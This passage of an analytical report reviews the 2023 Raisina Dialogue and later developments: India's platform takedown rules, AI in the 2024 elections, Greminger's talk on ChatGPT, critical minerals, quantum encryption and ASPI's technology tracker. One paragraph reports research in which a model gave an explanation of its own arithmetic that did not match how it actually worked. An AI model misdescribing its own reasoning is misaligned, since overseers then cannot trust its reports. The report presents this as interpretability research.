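Some Indian journalists also thought the conference was too defensive about criticism of India's democracy. The Wire's *'Whose Democracy?'* objected to another session, on whether "liberal elite criticism of supposed institutional decay" was itself undemocratic. Given that the programme included this session, it is perhaps not surprising that the question about censorship got so little attention.

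### What India did next

In April 2023, the government adopted a version of the fact-checking rule that covered only claims about its own business. The Supreme Court suspended the fact-checking unit in March 2024, shortly before the general election, and the Bombay High Court struck the rule down that September in a case brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra and others.

India finally passed a data protection law in August 2023. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act generally requires companies to have consent or another lawful ground before they use people's data. It lets data leave the country unless the government restricts the destination, which is close to what Lovejoy wanted. However, the government can exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. The detailed rules came only in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their obligations.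 The rules also let the government require some large firms to keep certain data in India.

The government moved much faster on platforms. *The 3-Hour Countdown* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that from 20 February 2026, companies had three hours to remove unlawful content or risk losing safe harbour. The 2021 rules had allowed 36 hours after an official order. In August, Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) reported a limit of two hours for sensitive content and three hours for other unlawful posts after a valid direction.

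Fast removal helps someone whose face has appeared in a fake sexual video, because most of the harm may come in the first few hours. It is much less suitable for political jokes. A company that receives an order at two in the morning to remove a joke has three hours to decide whether the order is lawful. It could lose its legal protection if it leaves the joke up, and it risks very little by deleting it, so it will probably delete it.

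The government has also considered changing safe harbour itself. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported in November that platforms could become liable for content that their algorithms promote. According to Raj in *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms*, the government argues that social media companies are no longer passive carriers of information, much as Muniz had said at Raisina.

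According to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*, the proposal covers platforms that use algorithms to "rank, recommend or suppress content", which nearly every large social network does. The "reduce" part of Thukral's approach also fits that description, so a company could lose its protection by limiting how many people see a false story. The plan is at an early stage and needs Parliament's approval, and the final version may well be narrower.

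Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported in August that the IT ministry might soon issue a rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. The ministry could then impose new duties on platforms by issuing an advisory or guideline, without a new act or a debate in Parliament.

In a December advisory, the ministry asked platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect them, with the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This would help users, who can hardly challenge an order they don't know exists. But the advisory leaves out blocking orders under Section 69A of the IT Act, which the government uses for matters such as national security and public order. Political censorship is most likely in those cases,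 and users most need to see those orders.

### The elections of 2024

At the 2023 Raisina Dialogue, Thomas Greminger of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy warned that AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce. He was right, but researchers found less AI-made deception in the 2024 elections than many people had feared.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns used AI to translate speeches, for example, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan also judged that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

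In India, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard studied viral WhatsApp messages that several hundred users in Uttar Pradesh had shared with them in late 2023. About one per cent contained AI-made material. Meta reported that, on its own services, AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than one per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and its fact-checkers could rate only the content they found.

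These studies are reassuring about 2024, but less so about later elections, because AI-made video and voices have since become more convincing. They also count messages, but a single fake that reaches voters the night before a close election could matter more than many fakes that nobody believes.

The most serious case in 2024 depended more on coordinated promotion than on AI. In December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate who had come first. Critics said the published evidence was too weak to justify discarding millions of votes.

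## Artificial intelligence, chips and quantum technology

Thomas Greminger gave his warning about cheap disinformation in a breakfast talk on ChatGPT, the only item on the programme devoted to AI. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, spoke on the main stage, but his subject was internet connections. Other speakers mentioned AI only briefly. Nirmala Sitharaman said it had helped governments detect tax evasion, and a Coca-Cola executive suggested using it to manage water on farms.

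Speakers gave more time to technology as a source of national power. They discussed who controls the minerals and chips that modern industry needs, who can break whose codes, and how far democracies depend on China.

### Greminger on ChatGPT

Greminger, a Swiss diplomat, runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains officials and military officers. Greminger (2023) argued in *Trends at Raisina* that AI had reached a tipping point because ordinary people could now use it in plain English. Two days earlier, Samuel Bendahan, a Swiss member of parliament, had used ChatGPT to draft a parliamentary request for better regulation of such tools.

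Greminger saw wider access to knowledge as the main benefit. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could ask a chatbot what a new housing law means, and in a very unequal society that might narrow the gap between people who have advisers and people who don't. He added that people without advisers would need access to the tool and the skill to use it. Other speakers had set much the same condition for digital payments.

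Greminger also expected AI to change lobbying, a point the conference report omits. He said ChatGPT could already judge with 75.3 per cent accuracy whether a bill was relevant to a company, draft a letter to Congress and suggest amendments. The figure appears to come from an experiment by the legal scholar John Nay with a model closely related to ChatGPT. Most of the bills in the test were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would have scored only slightly lower, at about 71 per cent. But the models have improved enormously since then, and Greminger's underlying worry remains sound. If anyone can produce a thousand plausible letters to a regulator, officials will find it harder to tell what the public thinks, and groups that can pay for the best systems may gain the most.

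On disinformation he was quoting OpenAI's own researchers, who had written in 2019 that their models could make such campaigns cheaper.

Greminger thought AI could help diplomats by analysing past negotiations and predicting the outcome of current ones, though it might also weaken trust in diplomats and their institutions. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, was later more cautious about prediction. According to NDTV's *S Jaishankar on How AI Is Reshaping Diplomacy*, he found AI tools useful but said they could not yet predict intent. Intent is usually what negotiators most want to know, and a model cannot learn a leader's latest decision from records of past concessions. Jaishankar had first noticed the technology when his staff's papers sounded more like him than usual, and he discovered that they were using ChatGPT.

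In his talk, Greminger said that nuclear-armed states were racing to use AI in hypersonic missiles and uncrewed submarines. He feared disguised attacks on nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders to their forces. He also said that military AI shortens the time for decisions. If hackers fed false data into a warning system and it reported incoming missiles, a president with twenty minutes could check a second source, but one with five minutes might not be able to.

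In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but it doesn't remove the danger Greminger described, since a human can also rush into war because of false data.

### Opening the black box

Greminger's main remedy was to open ChatGPT's "black box" and make sure each answer came with the sources and databases behind it. He also wanted a new ethical agenda for AI in political advertising, backed by global agreement.

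One of the remedy's two tasks is to show where an answer comes from. The ChatGPT of March 2023 couldn't do this reliably, because it wasn't looking anything up. Training on a vast amount of text had adjusted billions of numbers inside the model, which it used to produce one likely word after another. It had no list of sources to provide, and it often invented references when users asked for them.

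This part has since become much easier because chatbots now routinely search the web and link to the pages they find, though readers still have to open the links. In 2025, journalists checked about 3,000 answers to news questions for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in almost a third. Newer models probably do better, but a link still shows only that a page exists and may be relevant, not that the model relied on it.

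Tracing an answer to the training data is harder. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released a tool in 2025 that finds passages in its models' training data that match their answers word for word. The institute can do this because it publishes the data, which the largest companies do not. The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. This helps regulators and authors, but doesn't tell a user why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

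The other task is to explain how the model reached its answer, which researchers can only partly do. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school, which was plausible but didn't match the actual calculation. Researchers have learned more since, but in 2026 they still can't fully explain how a large model produces an ordinary paragraph.

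Greminger was right to ask for sources, and companies have supplied a useful version of them. But sources do little to reduce the dangers he had described a few minutes earlier. Someone who uses AI to write a fake news story will delete the references, and citing sources does not make uncrewed submarines less dangerous.

### Tempest or lighthouse

Greminger began with a question that he said Vinay Mohan Kwatra, India's foreign secretary, had asked at the opening dinner: was ChatGPT a tempest or a lighthouse? Greminger answered that it could become either, depending on how people handled it. Only Greminger and his centre report the question. The Observer Research Foundation does not mention ChatGPT in its summary of Kwatra's speech, and reports only that he referred to rapid changes in technology and "split views on its governance".

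In "Age of the Intelligent Machine", ORF's chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, argued that the quiet spread of automated rules deserved more attention than chatbots, and he asked how democratic or intrusive those rules would be. This was a perceptive point about 2023, when software was already deciding who got a loan or which posts people saw. It was less accurate as a forecast, because chatbots became one of the main ways people use AI, and the same models now carry out long tasks on their own.

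Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, called advances in AI a grey area and linked their ethics to data privacy. Four weeks later Italy's data protection authority, which is independent of her government, temporarily blocked ChatGPT over its handling of personal data. Meloni raised AI again at the United Nations that September and planned to make it central to Italy's G7 presidency, according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*. At the G7 summit in June 2024 she put AI first among the subjects for a session with invited countries, and Pope Francis was among the opening speakers.

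Some of the main questions in AI safety are missing from the record. Judging by Greminger's text and ORF's summaries, nobody asked whether developers can make a very capable system pursue the goals they intend, or what governments should do if people lose control of one. The record also contains no proposal to test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and no discussion of whether AI might speed up its own development.

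Researchers had been raising these problems for years, but the problems had barely reached foreign ministries. GPT-4 came out ten days after the conference closed, and about a week later a widely signed open letter called for a six-month pause in training stronger systems. The programme would probably have been different if the conference had been held in April.

### Minerals and chips

The panel "Materials that Matter", on the evening of 3 March, discussed the supply chains behind electronics and clean energy. The speakers disagreed at first about what to call the problem. Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it a battle because she believed China saw it as one. Tobias Billström, Sweden's foreign minister, saw a chance for cooperation and wanted the EU to conclude trade agreements quickly with India, Australia and Indonesia. Rajeev Chandrasekhar,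 India's junior minister for information technology, preferred "competition" and wanted democracies to plan together for technology, talent and resources.

Each word suggests a different policy. A government in a battle will pay a lot to avoid buying from the enemy, whereas one in a competition may keep buying Chinese parts while it builds up its own industry. Tony Abbott, the former Australian prime minister, took the position closest to Oertel's. He argued that buying cheaply from China had created a dependence that would be expensive to escape, and that countries should accept the cost.

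Tadashi Maeda, chairman of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, said that China used scarcity as a weapon, particularly with rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Japan had lost access to Chinese rare earths for a time during a dispute in 2010. Electric car motors usually need these magnets. Several countries mine the ore, but China does most of the refining, so a carmaker that buys from an Australian mine can still depend on a Chinese refinery. After China restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers had to stop production lines.

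Oertel said that complete separation from China was a myth, and that other countries could learn from China's early investment in green technology. By the end, the panel agreed on spreading supply chains across more countries and relying on trusted partners.

That conclusion looks less attractive to a country outside the circle of trust. At a dinner on climate finance the evening before, India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, had criticised the Minerals Security Partnership, a US-led group for securing mineral supplies, as a club of rich and resource-rich nations that left developing countries at a disadvantage. India joined the partnership in June 2023, which shows that it preferred to be a member but not that his criticism was wrong.

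ORF's summary describes chip factories as "being set up domestically", but India had no large commercial chip factory under construction at the time. One prominent plan, by the Indian company Vedanta and Taiwan's Foxconn, collapsed in July 2023. The government approved a factory by Tata and Taiwan's Powerchip in February 2024.

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but it was an awkward subject for the hosts because India has no formal diplomatic relations with it. The only speaker listed for the small "Chip Wars" session was Szu-Chien Hsu of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research. The booklet gives a country for most speakers, but not for Hsu. A main-stage panel discussed a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, but in ORF's summary the economic discussion is about sanctions, shipping and China's grain imports, not chips.

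### Quantum threats and the Quad

"The Quantum Gulf", a lunch on 4 March, was about technology cooperation within the Quad. The organisers asked how its four members could defend themselves against a "quantum onslaught" from China, which they said was spending tens of billions of dollars on quantum technology.

The main fear about quantum computers is that they could break encryption. When someone logs in to a bank, the phone and the bank's computer agree on a secret key using mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses the behaviour of very small particles to calculate, could solve some of the most widely used of these problems. An intelligence agency can also copy encrypted messages today and keep them until it has such a machine, which matters most for information that stays sensitive for years, such as the name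 of an informant.

Johanna Weaver of the Australian National University advised the group to focus on encryption instead of quantum computers. ORF's summary uses the term "quantum encryption", which can mean sending keys using quantum physics. But it also mentions "quantum resilience", so Weaver more likely meant new mathematical methods that run on ordinary computers and should resist quantum attack. If so, this was the most practical advice of the session, because governments can start replacing old encryption without knowing when a quantum computer will be able to break it. The United States published its first standards for such methods in August 2024.

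Most of the discussion was about familiar kinds of cyberattacks. Rajesh Pant, India's national cybersecurity coordinator, called them the biggest immediate man-made economic risk to countries and said attackers created 400,000 pieces of malicious software a month. He named AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as the Quad's three areas for joint work. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, worried that China could use popular consumer apps for propaganda and cyberattacks. He wanted the Quad countries to research AI together and set standards for its transparency.

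Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft distinguished between two ways of naming an attacker. A company may be able to show which servers an attack came from and which tools it used. Publicly blaming a foreign government is a political decision, and India might reasonably decide differently from the United States even if both accept the evidence. Hogan-Burney said Microsoft shared information about threats with all four governments and let them inspect its code. This helps the governments but also makes Microsoft harder to replace.

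The speakers were less sure what the Quad was for. Satoru Nagao of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, considered military cooperation part of its purpose, but warned that Japanese researchers would stay away if Japan tried to use shared technology for military purposes. Pant called it strategic cooperation and played down the idea of an alliance. Weaver recommended technical and apolitical work, such as joint action against ransomware and links between national emergency response teams. The Quad's leaders took a similar approach that May when they agreed on principles for secure software, which did not require them to decide whether they would ever fight together.

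### War and dependence

In the programme, the question for "The Future of Conflict" was whether admirals and generals still mattered or whether "black-box algorithms" were now the real headquarters. The panel of four admirals and a general thought that commanders still mattered. John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, expected AI to help commanders make better decisions in real time, and Japan's Koji Yamazaki said that AI and uncrewed vehicles could save lives. Ben Key, the head of the British navy, said that AI could process data faster than people but could not take over command because it lacked instinct and an understanding of risk. Keeping a human in command is a sensible rule, but it doesn't guarantee much human judgement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list will probably approve nearly all of them. Greminger had raised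 the problem of shrinking decision time at breakfast that morning, but it does not appear in the summary of this panel.

The closing panel, "Showstopper", was about dependence on other countries' technology. Its moderator, Justin Bassi, argued that trade had once seemed to make conflict less likely, but that one-sided dependence allowed a stronger country to coerce a weaker one. Jane Holl Lute, a former American homeland security official, asked how to build a trustworthy system from parts that nobody can fully trust, which is a problem for any country that buys foreign chips or software. Gunda Reire of Latvia's foreign ministry said that sanctions were leaving Russia short of technology for drones and other weapons. This proved too hopeful, as Russia kept obtaining Western chips through other countries and greatly increased its drone production. Reinhard Bütikofer, a German member of the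 European Parliament, wanted democracies to cooperate against authoritarian states without defending rich countries' privileges against poorer countries that want to rise. He cited a new study which, in ORF's paraphrase, found that China led in 37 of 44 critical technologies.

### Counting China's lead

The study was the Critical Technology Tracker, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that gets much of its money from the Australian government. The US State Department funded the study. ASPI released it as the conference opened, and two ASPI researchers presented it in the Ideas Pod. Bassi, who was moderating when Bütikofer cited it, is ASPI's executive director.

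ASPI's researchers collected about 2.2 million scientific papers published between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them into 44 fields, such as electric batteries and quantum sensors. In each field they took the most-cited 10% of papers and worked out each country's share. They also estimated the risk of a monopoly from how far the leading country was ahead of the second and how many of the top ten institutions it had.

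The United States led in the other seven fields, including chip design and manufacture, quantum computing and natural language processing, the field behind ChatGPT. ASPI has since added more technologies, and China's lead has grown.

| Edition | Technologies | China first | United States first |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 44 | 37 | 7 |
| August 2024 | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 66 | 8 |

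The 2024 edition also looked back two decades and found that the United States had led in 60 of the 64 technologies between 2003 and 2007. India was among the top five countries in 45 of the 64 by 2024.

These figures are about research, but Bütikofer's version, at least as ORF reports it, doesn't mention that. A country can publish excellent papers on jet engines and still have to buy its engines abroad. Companies also keep much of their best work secret, so a count of papers will leave out a good deal of what the leading AI companies know. When OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, it withheld the model's size and training details.

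Citations are also a weak measure because scientists tend to cite colleagues in their own country. Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found in *Paper Tiger?* (2024) that this tendency was stronger in China than in any other major country. When they corrected for it across all of science, China fell to fourth place, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Their correction doesn't apply directly to ASPI's fields, but it suggests the tracker overstates China's lead.

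ASPI argues that strong research is an early sign of strong industry later. China's success in batteries and solar panels supports this, so the tracker is a reasonable warning about where China may be ahead in ten years, though it is a poor guide to which country can make the best chips now.

### India's later steps on AI

Six months after Raisina, the G20 leaders promised in their declaration a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI that would maximise its benefits and take account of its risks (Sharma, 2023, *AI Governance in India*). Sharma also describes an ORF discussion that November. The participants doubted that India needed new AI laws but recommended an agency to license AI providers, which would be hard to set up without a new law.

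In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began with Britain's 2023 meeting on AI safety. At the session on digital public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch, the moderator, C.V. Madhukar, said that India wanted to use American, Chinese and other models for its own benefit. Saibal Chakraborty of Boston Consulting Group described a government scheme that offered start-ups more than 38,000 AI processors for less than a dollar an hour, treating computing power as shared infrastructure, as India had treated payments. Unlike UPI, the payments system India built itself, most of these processors are American designs, and their supply depends partly on US export rules.
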